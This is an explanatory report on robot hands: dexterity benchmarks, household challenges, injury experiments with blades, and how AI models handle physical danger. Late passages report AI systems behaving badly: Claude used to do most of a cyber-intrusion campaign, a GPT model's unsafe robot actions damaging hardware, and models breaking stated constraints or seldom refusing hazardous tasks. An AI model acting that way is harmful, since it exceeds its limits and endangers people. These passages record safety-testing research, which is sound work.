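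Adding touch is the obvious next step, but how the network uses it matters. A team at Carnegie Mellon University and Bosch trained a humanoid to predict what its hands would feel next as well as what to do, and tested it on five tasks, including folding towels, arranging books and serving tea. According to Infobae's *El “touch dreaming”, la técnica de inteligencia artificial* (2026), its success rate was 90.9% higher than that of earlier models. This gain is relative, so it could mean a rise from 40% to about 76%. Predicting touch in a compressed form also produced 30% more successes than using the raw readings. Other researchers now record the pressure across a person's whole hand as it moves, and reward a robot for reproducing the contacts as well as the motion.

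### Testing the hand by itself

A robot may drop a cup because of a poor hand or poor software. Liconti and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, tried to measure the hand with an 18-task benchmark called POMDAR. Six tasks involve picking up and moving an object. The other twelve involve moving an object within the hand, for example working scissors or chopsticks, turning a wheel or removing a screw. Rods, rails and notches hold many of the objects in place, so that the robot cannot move its arm to make up for what its fingers cannot do. Any laboratory with a 3D printer can make the equipment.

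Each attempt gets a score:

Score = 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × speed

Correctness is the share of the task completed. Speed is the average human time divided by the robot's time, and the human times come from six people who did each task three times. A hand that clears three of four curves and takes five times as long as a person scores 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64. A hand that finishes the task but takes ten times as long as a person scores 0.82. A hand can therefore score high and still be far too slow for a factory.

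The team tested four versions of one hand, ranging from two fingers with 5 degrees of freedom to five fingers with 16. One operator controlled all four with a motion-capture glove and recorded 20 attempts at most tasks, or 1,140 in total over about 25 hours.

All four versions could grasp all six objects. Going from two fingers to three helped substantially, mainly because the grip was steadier, but going from three to five added little unless the fingers could also spread sideways. Only certain versions could use chopsticks or do some of the squeezing tasks. The extra joints made almost no difference for scissors, screws and pinching. No version could reliably do the hardest tasks, which involved turning an object repeatedly without dropping it.

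This is good evidence that more joints help with some tasks but not others. It is weaker evidence about robots working alone, because a human did the planning. The team also tested its own laboratory's hand, which could bias the results, although comparing versions of the same hand leaves less room for favouritism than comparing it with a rival's. Scores fell when the operator used a headset instead of the glove, mainly because the thumb hid the other fingers from the headset's cameras.

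DexBench covers the jobs that factories, warehouses and service businesses want done. *Hand dexterity remains a barrier to automation* (Ryu, Ahn and Cho, 2026) divides this work into 18 basic tasks and about 80 typical cases. It rates each task by how hard the object is to see and control, and by the skill required. The five skills are finding a secure grip, making contact in the right place, acting at the right moment, sensing force, and breaking a job into steps so that the robot can recover from a mistake. Lifting a box takes one of them, while plugging in an electrical connector takes all five.

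Ryu and two colleagues work for RLWRLD, the robotics company behind the DexBench benchmark. Several large companies have endorsed DexBench, but Ryu and colleagues give no robot's score on it, so it can't yet show whether hands are improving. According to the newsletter article on benchmarking, laboratories define "grasp" and "success" differently and record touch in formats that others cannot compare. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time in one laboratory may therefore be worse than one that succeeds 60% of the time in another.

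### Holson's household challenges

In September 2025 Holson filmed himself doing fifteen chores and offered medals to the first robots that could do the same. He required an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working without human control. The robot could take up to ten times as long as he did. The table shows how far robots had got by April 2026.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
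|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: done | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: done |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: done | Turn a sock inside out: done | Hang and button a dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels: done | Make a peanut butter sandwich: done | Unlock a door with a key: done in an easier form |
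| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: done | Use a dog-waste bag: done | Peel an orange without tools: claimed, unconfirmed |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a sponge: done | Clean peanut butter off its own hand: done | Wash a greasy pan: done |

IHMC Robotics opened the round-knob door in 18 seconds, and Sunday Robotics rolled the socks. Physical Intelligence had done nearly all the other tasks by December 2025, using simple grippers and no force sensors. Scientific American credits it with 11 of the 15 tasks. That number appears to include the orange, which the robot peeled with a tool, though Physical Intelligence doesn't count that as a success. The company also says the dress shirt was physically impossible for its robot because the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve.

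Holson wanted a person to drop a keyring into the robot's hand, and the robot to line up the right key without putting it down. Physical Intelligence made the task easier by letting the robot pick the key up from a table. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*, Holson lists a one-handed version as still unclaimed.

One good video is enough to win a medal, so the medals don't measure reliability. Physical Intelligence reports that its policies succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and were often inconsistent, but it doesn't say how many attempts it made. If it made ten at each task, a robot with a true success rate of 52% could easily have succeeded anywhere from two to eight times on a given task. The company says it did not try to maximize its success rate, and that most tasks needed less than 9 hours of training data.

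The result is still impressive, because an outsider set the tasks and meant them to be hard. Holson had expected the most difficult ones to take a year or more. Companies normally choose their own demonstrations and can pick ones that suit their robots.

In April 2026 the Chinese company Xingdong Era claimed to have beaten Physical Intelligence at three of the challenges. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports that the company's robot peeled an orange with its hands alone, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot did with a tool. It was also 25% faster at the key task and 30% faster at the sock task. Peeling an orange by hand is one of the hardest fingertip tasks on the list, and no independent laboratory appears to have repeated the claimed result.

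Holson has since set harder tasks, including separating an egg yolk, hammering in a nail, sorting a hand of cards and putting on a duvet cover. Another requires robots to clean up a ketchup spill without leaving residue, because commenters suspected that some robots in the first round had waved a sponge around without cleaning much. He says today's robots have the dexterity of a three-year-old and the patience of a computer.

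### Public contests

A company can film a task fifty times and publish the best attempt. A public contest is a tougher test because the robot has to perform when its turn comes. When Figure released videos of its robots' dexterity soon after Physical Intelligence's success, *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* questioned the timing.

More than 2,000 robots entered the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. Two of them ran 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt's world record. The robots had more trouble with practical events such as hammering nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026). Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, found these events more revealing than the sprints. Small surprises, such as a cable at the wrong angle or a package that shifted, showed that robots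 are poor at noticing problems and recovering from them.

Roberts thinks sending people to the Moon is more straightforward than building a humanoid that can reliably load and unload a dishwasher. Part of the difficulty is that small error rates add up over a full load. A robot that handles each item correctly 99% of the time would get through 30 items without a mistake 74% of the time. At 95% per item, it would get through about one load in five without a mistake. People drop plates too, but they usually notice and deal with the pieces.

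No contest or published study has yet fully and independently measured how well an autonomous robot hand works over many attempts with unfamiliar objects. The US standards institute NIST and others planned public humanoid challenges for a conference in California on 6–9 December 2026. These challenges could provide some of the missing evidence.

### Can video teach dexterity?

Brooks thinks today's humanoid companies will fail to produce dexterous robots because they collect the wrong data. His argument, from autumn 2025, runs as follows:

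1. Learning from huge amounts of data has worked for speech, images and text.
2. In each case, engineers first prepared the data in a way that suited human hearing, sight or language.
3. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch and force.
4. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.
5. So robots that learn from video alone will not become as dexterous as people.

Brooks concludes from three examples that successful learning depends on people choosing the right signals to feed in. Speech systems split sound into bands of frequencies, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image networks have a structure inspired by research on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models break text into common pieces of words.

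The history supports Brooks less than he suggests. A reader pointed out that language models also seemed to lack the right data. Sceptics had expected a machine to need experience of real things before it could use words well, and Brooks admits that the success of models trained on text alone surprised nearly everyone. Training on video could likewise work for robot hands. But the reader also noted that language models had the whole internet to learn from, while no dataset of that size exists for manipulation.

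Human reliance on touch also doesn't prove that robots need it. Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives largely independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from that of a factory worker or nurse, and that humanoid companies promise to replace such workers without changing the job. He gave the example of reaching into a bag, where no ordinary camera could guide the hand, and finding an object by feel and pulling it out.

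Holson works closely with Brooks at the same company, and Brooks cited Holson's list of household tasks as evidence of what robots could not do. Within months, robots without force sensors had done most of the tasks. Holson had assumed that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. He now says he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could achieve.

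The robots seem to have estimated force by sight. A camera on the wrist films the rubber fingers bending, the knife deflecting and the bread squashing. If a rubber fingertip gave way by 1 mm for each newton and the camera could detect a movement of 0.2 mm, the robot could detect a force of 0.2 N, slightly less than the smallest force the King's College gripper can measure. That gripper also works by filming soft material as it deforms, but its camera is inside the fingertip. Vision and touch are therefore less distinct than Brooks's argument requires.

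Zaki Hussein, the head of the touch-sensor company Touchlab, told Smith that a robot's hand often blocks an outside camera's view just as it grasps something. Hussein has a commercial interest in pointing this out, but the problem is real, and a wrist camera only reduces it.

These results don't refute Brooks's narrower claim about learning from video of people either. Physical Intelligence trained its robots on demonstrations in which people controlled a robot, so each image was paired with the exact movement the robot made. Video of a person folding a shirt contains no such record. Half of the attempts also failed, so the robots were still far less skilled than a factory worker. Brooks had written that anyone could easily think of another fifteen or thirty tasks, and Holson's second list includes some.

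Touch is also becoming easier to record, which would weaken Brooks's claim that nobody has the right data. He himself praises an MIT device in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached about 10 cm away. The robot hand copies the person's fingers and records what it touches, while the person feels some of the force through the joints. If robots become dexterous this way, it would support Brooks's view that touch matters, but it would have happened sooner than he expected.

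Brooks has a second objection, which better sensors would not resolve. Most policies choose an action from the current sensor readings. Brooks suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, so a robot would have to learn both the plan and the adjustments. The gain from predicting touch in the Carnegie Mellon and Bosch experiments is at least consistent with this idea.

The evidence since 2025 suggests that robots can do useful work with tools without touch sensors, but not yet that they can match a human hand without them.

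### Forecasts

Forecasts of skilled robot hands differ by decades, partly because they are about different achievements.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Investors who spoke to Brooks | By autumn 2025 | Humanoids take over most human jobs within two years |
| Brooks | Autumn 2025 | More than ten years until the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity |
| Holson | September 2025 | 3 to 10 years until a robot can hang the dress shirt |
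| Holson | 2026 | Home robots at least six years away |
| Roberts | August 2026 | "A very long way to go" before humanoids help in homes, but perhaps less than people think |

Brooks calls it "pure fantasy" to expect humanoids to do manual work as well as people, and more cheaply, within decades. His ten-year forecast about minimal dexterity is easier to test, although he doesn't define the term. A humanoid that carries bins at a profit would probably not count as minimally dexterous, since carrying bins takes little more than a firm grip.

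Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away. After seeing the results of his challenges, he cut that to at least six, which means 2032 or later. He did not cut it further because turning a successful video into a product can take many years. The self-driving cars that became Waymo were on the road in 2009, but he could not buy a ride in one until 2024.

His record suggests some caution about long forecasts. Robots completed nearly all his first challenges about 15 months sooner than he expected. But he was forecasting first successes, and Waymo took 15 years to get from early driving to a service he could buy.

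Home robots could arrive in the early 2030s even if Brooks is right about human-level hands. A robot with two rubber fingers and a good camera might fold laundry well enough to sell but still be unable to find a key at the bottom of a bag.

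## Which harms need skilled hands

How well a robot's clumsy hands protect people depends on the harm. A robot that cannot find a key at the bottom of a bag can still trap somebody against a wall, because that takes no fingers. The table sorts several harms by the dexterity a robot needs to cause them.

| Harm | Dexterity needed | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Crushing or trapping a person | None | A heavy body or strong motors |
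| Falling on someone | None | Height and weight |
| Blocking a way out | None | A body that people cannot quickly move |
| Cutting or stabbing with a tool fixed to the arm | Very little | A sharp edge and a moderate push |
| Dropping a load or spilling a hot pan | A simple gripper | Something heavy or hot within reach |
| Undercooking food, giving the wrong medicine, dropping a patient, operating the wrong switch | Enough for someone to give the robot the job | An error that nobody catches |

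Even a small delivery robot can block a way out. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, wrote in Bloomberg CityLab that one had stopped on the ramp between road and pavement while she was crossing, so she could not get off the road as the traffic lights changed. A large humanoid would be harder to push aside. Dragging a switched-off Digit 5 across a floor would take roughly 760 N if the coefficient of friction is 0.6. Digit 5 also sits down when people come very close, so a crowd trying to evacuate might make it sit in the aisle they need.

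A robot needs only a simple gripper to pick up a pan of hot oil. A litre of oil at 180 °C holds about 260 kilojoules more heat than it would at body temperature, over 200 times the energy of a falling Digit 5. Only a small part of that heat would reach anyone's skin, but even a weak robot could cause a severe burn.

Dropping a patient takes no skill, but nobody will let a robot lift patients until it can do so properly nearly every time. Clumsy hands therefore prevent this harm by keeping the robot out of the job. Suppose a hospital tests a robot that hands out the wrong medicine one time in ten. The hospital rejects it, and no patient is harmed. Then the makers cut the error rate to one in 10,000, and hospitals use the robots for 10 million doses a year. Patients now get 1,000 wrong doses a year from the robots, even though the error rate is a thousand times lower. Whether patients are worse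 off depends on who would otherwise have done the work. If nurses make three such errors in 10,000 doses, the robots prevent 2,000 errors a year.

Employers can also lower the skill a job requires. Picking out a single small tablet is hard for most robot hands, but some pharmacies already seal each patient's doses in labelled pouches, which a robot with two rubber fingers can carry. That robot could then harm a patient by taking a pouch to the wrong bed.

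### A knife on a light arm

The German Aerospace Center's 14 kg arm did not injure a volunteer in blunt impacts, even at 2.7 m/s. Its developers then fitted it with sharp tools. In *Soft-tissue injury in robotics*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2010) describe experiments on biological tissue that they believed were the first in robotics. *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2011) gives a fuller account.

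The group chose a scalpel, a kitchen knife, a steak knife, scissors and a screwdriver. They glued each one into a rigid mounting on the robot's arm, so that no loose grip would soften the blow. The robot therefore needed no hand to hold them. They tested the tools on a block of silicone, then on the leg of a dead pig, and finally on Haddadin's own arm.

In one test, the arm drove the kitchen knife into the silicone at 0.25 m/s, aiming for a point 8 cm below the surface. With collision detection off, the knife went in 3.5 cm and the force reached 220 N. According to Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen*, a basic mechanism that protects the arm itself from overload stopped the knife there, and such a wound is deep enough to reach the heart.

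| Test | Detection off | Detection on |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen knife in silicone | 35 mm deep at 220 N | Less than about 6 mm deep |
| Sharp tools in a pig's leg | Deep wounds, some potentially lethal | Shallower wounds, sometimes none |
| Knife against Haddadin's arm | Not tried | A scratch at 0.75 m/s, the hardest stab |

An arm that is harmless in a blunt collision can kill with a blade, even at low speed. The silicone test used 0.25 m/s, the speed that the robot safety standard of the time recommended for working alongside people. The 220 N force is also below the 280 N that the later contact rules allow for a brief push on the chest. Both limits assume a blunt surface.

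The arm's low weight gave little protection because its motors did most of the work. With an effective mass of 4 kg at 0.25 m/s, the moving arm carried only

½ × 4 × 0.25² = 0.125 J.

If the force rose steadily from zero to 220 N over 35 mm, driving in the knife took

½ × 220 × 0.035 ≈ 3.9 J,

about thirty times as much. The motors supplied the difference as they kept pushing towards the target.

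A weak grip would limit the force of a stab like this. If two fingertips each press on a handle with 30 N and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, the handle starts to slip once the push along the blade exceeds 2 × 0.5 × 30 = 30 N. That offers some protection against a home robot with rubber fingers, though a very sharp blade needs less force than this kitchen knife did. An engineer who wants a robot to cut reliably can remove this limit by bolting the blade to the arm.

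### Why software can stop a blade

A hard blow to the head is over within 10 milliseconds, too soon for software to soften it. But a blade moving at 0.25 m/s takes 140 milliseconds to go 35 mm deep. Soft tissue gives way gradually, so the force builds up slowly enough for the arm to detect it and stop.

The arm detects contact through torque sensors in its joints. A computer calculates the torque each joint should need for the planned movement and treats any difference from the measured torque as an outside force. This works for contact anywhere along the arm. Haddadin, Parusel and colleagues describe in *Safe Acting and Manipulation in Human Environments* how the software then grades the contact by severity and picks a response. The arm can stop abruptly or go slack, with its motors supporting only its own weight. Going slack removes most of the danger in a slow stab, because the motors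 supply most of the energy.

This protection weakens quickly as speed rises. Ignoring the resistance of the tissue, a blade goes in to a depth of

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t the time the arm takes to react and a how hard it brakes. With invented values of 10 milliseconds and 20 m/s², a blade at 0.25 m/s stops after about 4 mm. At 1 m/s it goes in 35 mm, as deep as the slow stab with no detection at all. Robots that handle blades near people therefore need a low speed as well as good software.

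The trial on Haddadin's arm is encouraging but limited. He had designed the safety system himself, and he held his arm out in the air, where it could move back. The result may not apply to a cook's hand pressed against a chopping board, which can't move away.

Cutting food also poses a problem that stabbing a silicone block does not. The robot has to push against the food, and Live Science notes that the system could not tell a tomato from a baseball that had rolled onto the board. If a carrot takes 20 N to slice, an arm that stops at 10 N cannot slice it, but one that tolerates 20 N may cut a finger badly before it reacts. Haddadin, Parusel and colleagues describe software that reacts differently in open space and close to the object the robot is handling. This helps if someone walks into the arm while it is moving to the board, but it helps less at the board itself, where the cook's fingers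 are most likely to be. The group suggested adding cameras to track nearby people. *Researchers study knife-wielding robots* (2010) reports that they also had reservations about ever training robots to use bladed tools in the home.

A robot can cut someone without a knife, for example with a metal tray it is carrying or a sharp corner on its casing. In *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) measured the damage such edges can do. They used a pendulum to swing a wedge, an edge and a thin metal sheet at 1 to 2 m/s into pigs' feet, which stand in for human hands. The feet hung from a second pendulum so that they could recoil. In 1,080 collisions, they counted 107 skin cuts and seven tendon injuries. Blows at 70 degrees caused 80 of the cuts, and more glancing blows at 45 degrees caused the other 27. Head-on blows in an earlier study did more damage than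 either.

From such tests, Kirschner and colleagues derive a limit on the robot's kinetic energy for each shape, so that a robot holding a metal sheet would move more slowly than one holding a cushion. Software can easily enforce an energy limit because it depends only on the robot's effective mass and speed. But it would not prevent every stab. In the silicone test, the moving arm carried less energy than the roughly 0.7 J of the gentlest of these 1,080 collisions. A robot with a blade also needs a limit on how hard its motors keep pushing after contact.

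### Armed drones and ground robots

Armed drones show that small machines without hands can do serious harm. Some weigh only a few kilograms and, without weapons, would do limited damage by flying into a person. According to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, short-range drones caused more civilian casualties there in January 2025 than any other weapon, accounting for 27% of the deaths and 30% of the injuries. The Mission also noted that onboard cameras should help operators tell civilians from soldiers.

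Ground robots have killed people too. In July 2016 police in Dallas used a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot to deliver an explosive charge that killed a gunman who had shot dead five officers. In May 2024 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed a four-legged robot, which had no hands, carrying a rifle on its back during a joint exercise with Cambodia.

When a robot is armed, the weapon supplies the energy that does the harm. The robot's body only has to carry the weapon and get close enough to a person, so mobility matters a great deal, strength matters little, and dexterity hardly matters at all. A small, clumsy body therefore doesn't make an armed machine safe, although an ordinary camera drone is still a low-risk product in the hands of most buyers. A humanoid with skilled hands could in principle use weapons made for people, but an army that wants an armed robot has simpler options.

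Armed robots are therefore limited mostly by what people choose to allow. In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, Agility and Unitree, pledged in an open letter not to arm their general-purpose robots, and to review customers' plans for them where possible. The pledge does not bind other manufacturers, and a maker has little control over a robot after the sale. In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme situations. After protests, it reversed the vote a week later, but another vote could undo that reversal just as quickly.

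### Gentler handling

Dexterity brings robots closer to dangerous things because the useful jobs involve them. *Sharp and Acute Contact* (2014), a book chapter on robot safety, makes this point with tasks ranging from slicing bread to a craftsman's work. A robot that never touches a knife, a stove or a frail person won't be much help to someone who can no longer cook or get out of bed.

Skill also makes each contact gentler. A hand that can feel a glass slipping can hold it lightly and tighten only when necessary, while a hand without touch has to grip every glass tightly enough to hold a wet one. This difference matters more when the robot is holding an old man's wrist, which too tight a grip could injure.

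Hands and arms that fit themselves to a body also spread the load. If two hard grips with a total area of 20 square centimetres carry the weight of a 70 kg adult, the average pressure is about 350 kilopascals. If soft hands and forearms spread the weight over 600 square centimetres, the pressure falls to about 12 kilopascals. The total force is the same in both cases, so a limit low enough to prevent the painful lift would also prevent the comfortable one. To lift someone comfortably, the robot would also need to control where it applies the force.

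Robots can also take people out of danger. Ukrainian units use ground robots to bring back wounded soldiers from places where a stretcher party might come under fire. Bomb-disposal robots have done dangerous work for decades, usually with a simple gripper and a person at the controls. Electrical work is a less familiar example of dangerous work that robots can do.

### A humanoid at the switches

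Opening or closing a switch in an electrical substation can expose a worker to a shock or an arc flash, an explosive discharge through the air. Operating the wrong switch may cut power to customers or send it into equipment that someone is repairing. Utilities therefore make workers check each switch's label and location, and the order of the steps, before they touch anything.

In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an operator use a Unitree G1 to work two safety switches on a laboratory wall. The operator wore a virtual-reality headset and moved the robot's arms by moving their own. The robot had no working hand for this task and pushed the handles with a rigid 3D-printed tool on its right wrist. This suggests that a robot may need only a rigid tool and accurate aim to work a switch that people work by hand.

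The main danger was touching the neighbouring switch by accident. The robot's head camera measured the scene, and software turned the walls and the neighbouring switch into boxes that the tool had to stay 5 cm away from. The software then checked every command before the arm carried it out. If h is the distance left before the tool reaches the 5 cm margin, each command, about a fiftieth of a second apart, had to satisfy

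h after the step ≥ 0.65 × h before the step.

A tool that starts 10 cm outside the margin can therefore be no closer than 6.5 cm after one step, 4.2 cm after two and about 1.2 cm after five. It can keep approaching, but more slowly with each step, and by this rule it never crosses the margin. Safe commands pass through unchanged. If the operator keeps pushing at the margin, the arm returns to its starting position and waits for the operator to restart it.

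The operator worked the chosen switch in 10 of 12 rounds. Both failures came when the operator changed to the other switch, which the arm apparently could not reach from where the robot stood. In every round the operator also deliberately steered the tool towards the wrong switch, and the robot never touched it. The arm's measured position crossed the margin by less than 1 mm, probably because the arm lagged slightly behind its commands. In one round the tool got into a position that the software could not handle, and the arm froze for 61 seconds until the operator intervened. Freezing is better than hitting a switch, but it could be a problem during an emergency.

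Twelve rounds are too few to show that the system is safe. Even if the rounds were independent, a robot that hit the wrong switch in 22% of rounds would have a one-in-twenty chance of getting through all twelve without a mistake. The switches were not live, so the experiment provides no evidence about arcs or electromagnetic interference. Liu and colleagues tested the physical robot only with the safety software on. They compared it with unfiltered control in simulation, where the full system completed all nine runs safely and unfiltered control completed five of nine.

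The simulated robot pressed a button with one finger of a three-fingered hand. When the software allowed any part of the hand to touch the target, the middle finger pressed against the button's guard with 8 to 9 N of force, so the team had to allow contact by the index fingertip alone. The rigid tool had no extra fingers to keep out of the way, so a more capable hand can need more safety software.

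The software also protects people only from errors in aiming the tool. If the operator selects the wrong switch, the software will keep the tool away from the right one. A more skilled hand would not prevent that mistake, so the workers' checks before each step remain necessary. The robot's clearest benefit is that it keeps the operator at a safe distance when the mistake happens, though a colleague working on the circuit may still be in danger.

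### Harm without robot hands

A more basic objection is that clumsy robot hands offer little protection against a harmful AI system, because the system may not need a robot. It could act through computer networks, or pay people to do physical work, and people are still better with their hands than any robot.

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a small number of cases. People chose the targets, and Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work. The aim was to steal information, so the attack did not physically hurt anyone.

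However, network attacks can have physical effects. In December 2015 human hackers took control of computers at Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers remotely. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to the US government's cyber-security agency for industrial systems. The attackers didn't need a hand to do what the G1 did with a wrist tool. But a network attack can move only things that already have a motor and a connection. The Ukrainian companies restored power partly by sending staff to operate the equipment by hand.

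A model can hire people to do the harmful tasks that a robot's body can't. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and could pay staff from the company Andon Labs by the hour to fill the shelves. The shop lost money and did no harm, and the workers knew they were part of an experiment. But Claude got goods bought, carried and put in place without a body.

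Hired workers provide a check that a robot might not. They can ask what a job is for, refuse it or call the police. That check is weaker when each worker sees only one harmless-looking step. It is probably strongest for the crudest harms, since few people would agree to trap someone against a wall for money.

A robot's body still matters. A humanoid that falls or moves clumsily is most likely to hurt the people standing beside it, and this can happen without a network attack. But weak hands limit only the harm a household robot can do physically. Its software might still have access to the family's door locks, heating and credit card.

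## Autonomy, remote control and the number of robots

Autonomy is how far a robot chooses and carries out its actions without a person directing it. A household robot's software sometimes chooses what the robot does, but a person wearing a headset in another city may be moving its arms, or the robot may be replaying movements that an engineer recorded.

Gao and colleagues define autonomy a little differently, by how much a robot depends on human help to do a task, recover from trouble and carry on. The robot that danced at the hot pot restaurant in Cupertino was more autonomous by this definition than by the one based on who chooses the action. It needed no help until it knocked plates off the table, but it chose none of its steps. Asking who chose the action is more useful after an accident, because the answer points to whoever or whatever made the mistake.

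Autonomy is also different from dexterity. A person controlling a robot remotely can avoid handing a knife to a child even if the robot's own software cannot tell a child from a chair. The roles can also be reversed, with software making the decisions and a person providing the dexterity. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test in which a planning model chose each step and a person carried it out by controlling the robot remotely.

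A capable body is still dangerous under a poor controller. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which another team let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model, control a robot. The model's unsafe actions damaged the hardware and eventually halted the tests.

### Three ways to control a robot

According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), most robots follow fixed programs or a remote operator's commands. Control by a trained neural network is newer.

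| | Teleoperation | Fixed routine | Learned control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the action | A remote operator | The programmer, and whoever starts the routine | A neural network, within a task that a person sets |
| Response to a surprise | Around half a second | None, unless a separate sensor stops the robot | Milliseconds for balance, a second or more for some judgements |
| Typical failure | Misjudged distance or a lost connection | The right movement in the wrong place | A misread scene or an unfamiliar object |
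| Supervision | One person per robot, all the time | Somebody near the stop button | One person for several robots |

A remote operator can take roughly half a second to respond. People need about a quarter of a second to react to something they see, and the camera, video compression and network can add another quarter of a second. A robot walking at 1 m/s covers half a metre in that half-second. A foot moving at 5 m/s would cover 2.5 m, so a remote operator cannot stop a kick once it has started.

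Real humanoids combine these methods. Even when a person steers one, software keeps it upright, because no operator could correct its balance quickly enough. Digit 5's motor controllers update about 1,000 times a second, according to Infocity. Planning is much slower. Google DeepMind tested whether its planning model could pinpoint a critical moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, and the model was off by 0.96 seconds on average. A hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels almost half a metre in that time. Such a model might prevent a robot from giving coffee to a child, but it is too slow to stop the robot's hand from hitting someone.

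Learned control also fails often at ordinary tasks. According to Google DeepMind figures reprinted in gmagazine, a humanoid picked objects off a shelf in 76.3% of attempts and off the floor in 45.7%. It succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, although broken glass from a dropped bulb could cut someone.

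### Testing whether AI models recognise danger

An operator who sees a toddler with a pill in his mouth knows what is wrong, but a robot working alone needs software that can recognize the danger. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested the leading AI models of September 2025 on this ability. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, which makes one of the model families they tested.

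The injury data came from NEISS, which collects reports of around 500,000 injuries a year from the emergency departments of about 100 American hospitals. Each report includes a short description of the injury. The researchers selected descriptions from 2023 and balanced the kinds of injury so that common ones would not dominate the set. They then used AI models to generate 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos from the descriptions, and five people labelled each scenario and video.

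In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The AI model has to choose the most likely injury from a list, rate its severity, and judge whether a proposed action, such as alerting the grandmother, would help. The largest models from the three developers, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, picked the right kind of injury 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse at judging actions, where the best score was 74%.

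The models also did worse on video, with a gap of 40% for GPT-5, 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked for the last moment at which a humanoid could have prevented the injury, Gemini came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. Smaller models generally scored lower than large ones, which is a problem for robots because a small model can run quickly on the robot itself without waiting for a network.

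Jindal and colleagues also tested whether models stay within the limits of a robot's body. The first two columns of this table follow their list of constraints. The third gives suggested ways to enforce each one without an AI model.

| Constraint | Example | Possible check without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | Lift nothing over 20 kg | Torque sensors in the joints |
| Gripper or hand | Grasp nothing wider than the jaws can open | Sensors for jaw position and grip force |
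| Workspace | Keep the hand inside a set area | Joint sensors that give the hand's position |
| Permitted objects | Do not handle liquids | None that is simple |
| Temperature | Do not touch hot things | An infrared thermometer |
| Two arms | Use both arms for loads of 10–20 kg | Torque sensors in both arms |
| Working rules | Do not touch plugged-in devices | None for most rules |
| Combinations | Several of these at once | Depends on the combination |

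Each of the 164 tests paired an artificial image with a constraint. The model's instructions included the constraint, and a user asked the model to point to things in the image that the robot could safely handle. Pointing to any forbidden object counted as a violation. The models violated the constraint in 38.6% to 75% of tests.

Jindal and colleagues report the most errors on gripper limits and suggest that the models had seen too little about robot hardware, but their figures support this only weakly. Gripper questions made up 37 of the 164 questions (23%) and accounted for 26% of Claude Opus 4.1's violations and 20% of GPT-5's, about what one would expect if gripper limits were no harder than the others.

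The violation rates are not accident rates either. The team designed the images to be difficult and kept only those with at least one forbidden object, and the test involved pointing at pictures, not moving objects. A real arm that tried to lift a 25 kg box might fail. The results are more worrying for constraints that have no simple check, such as a ban on handling liquids.

The errors may be fairly easy to reduce. The team trained one of Google's robotics models on 200 further examples to list every object in the picture, check whether the constraint allowed each one, and only then answer. It then had the lowest violation rate of all. Because the training examples came from the same process as the test, some of the gain may reflect familiarity with that kind of picture.

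### Results since 2025

Graesser and Xu (2026) write in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that Google DeepMind's April 2026 model was better than its predecessor at obeying physical constraints, including a 20 kg lifting limit. In July the company reported that the next version could stop a humanoid robot when a person came near and resume work once the area was clear. It also released a benchmark that tests whether a model refuses unsafe tasks, triggers protective stops and asks a person for help when it is uncertain, according to its *Evals*.

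Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells customers not to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the ability to stop near people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

Tests by others are less encouraging. Leet and colleagues gave six AI models control of a pair of real robot arms and asked each model 20 times to do each of four unsafe tasks. Four of the models usually refused to stab a baby doll. But no model refused more than 5% of the requests to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster or a lithium battery pack in a pot of water.

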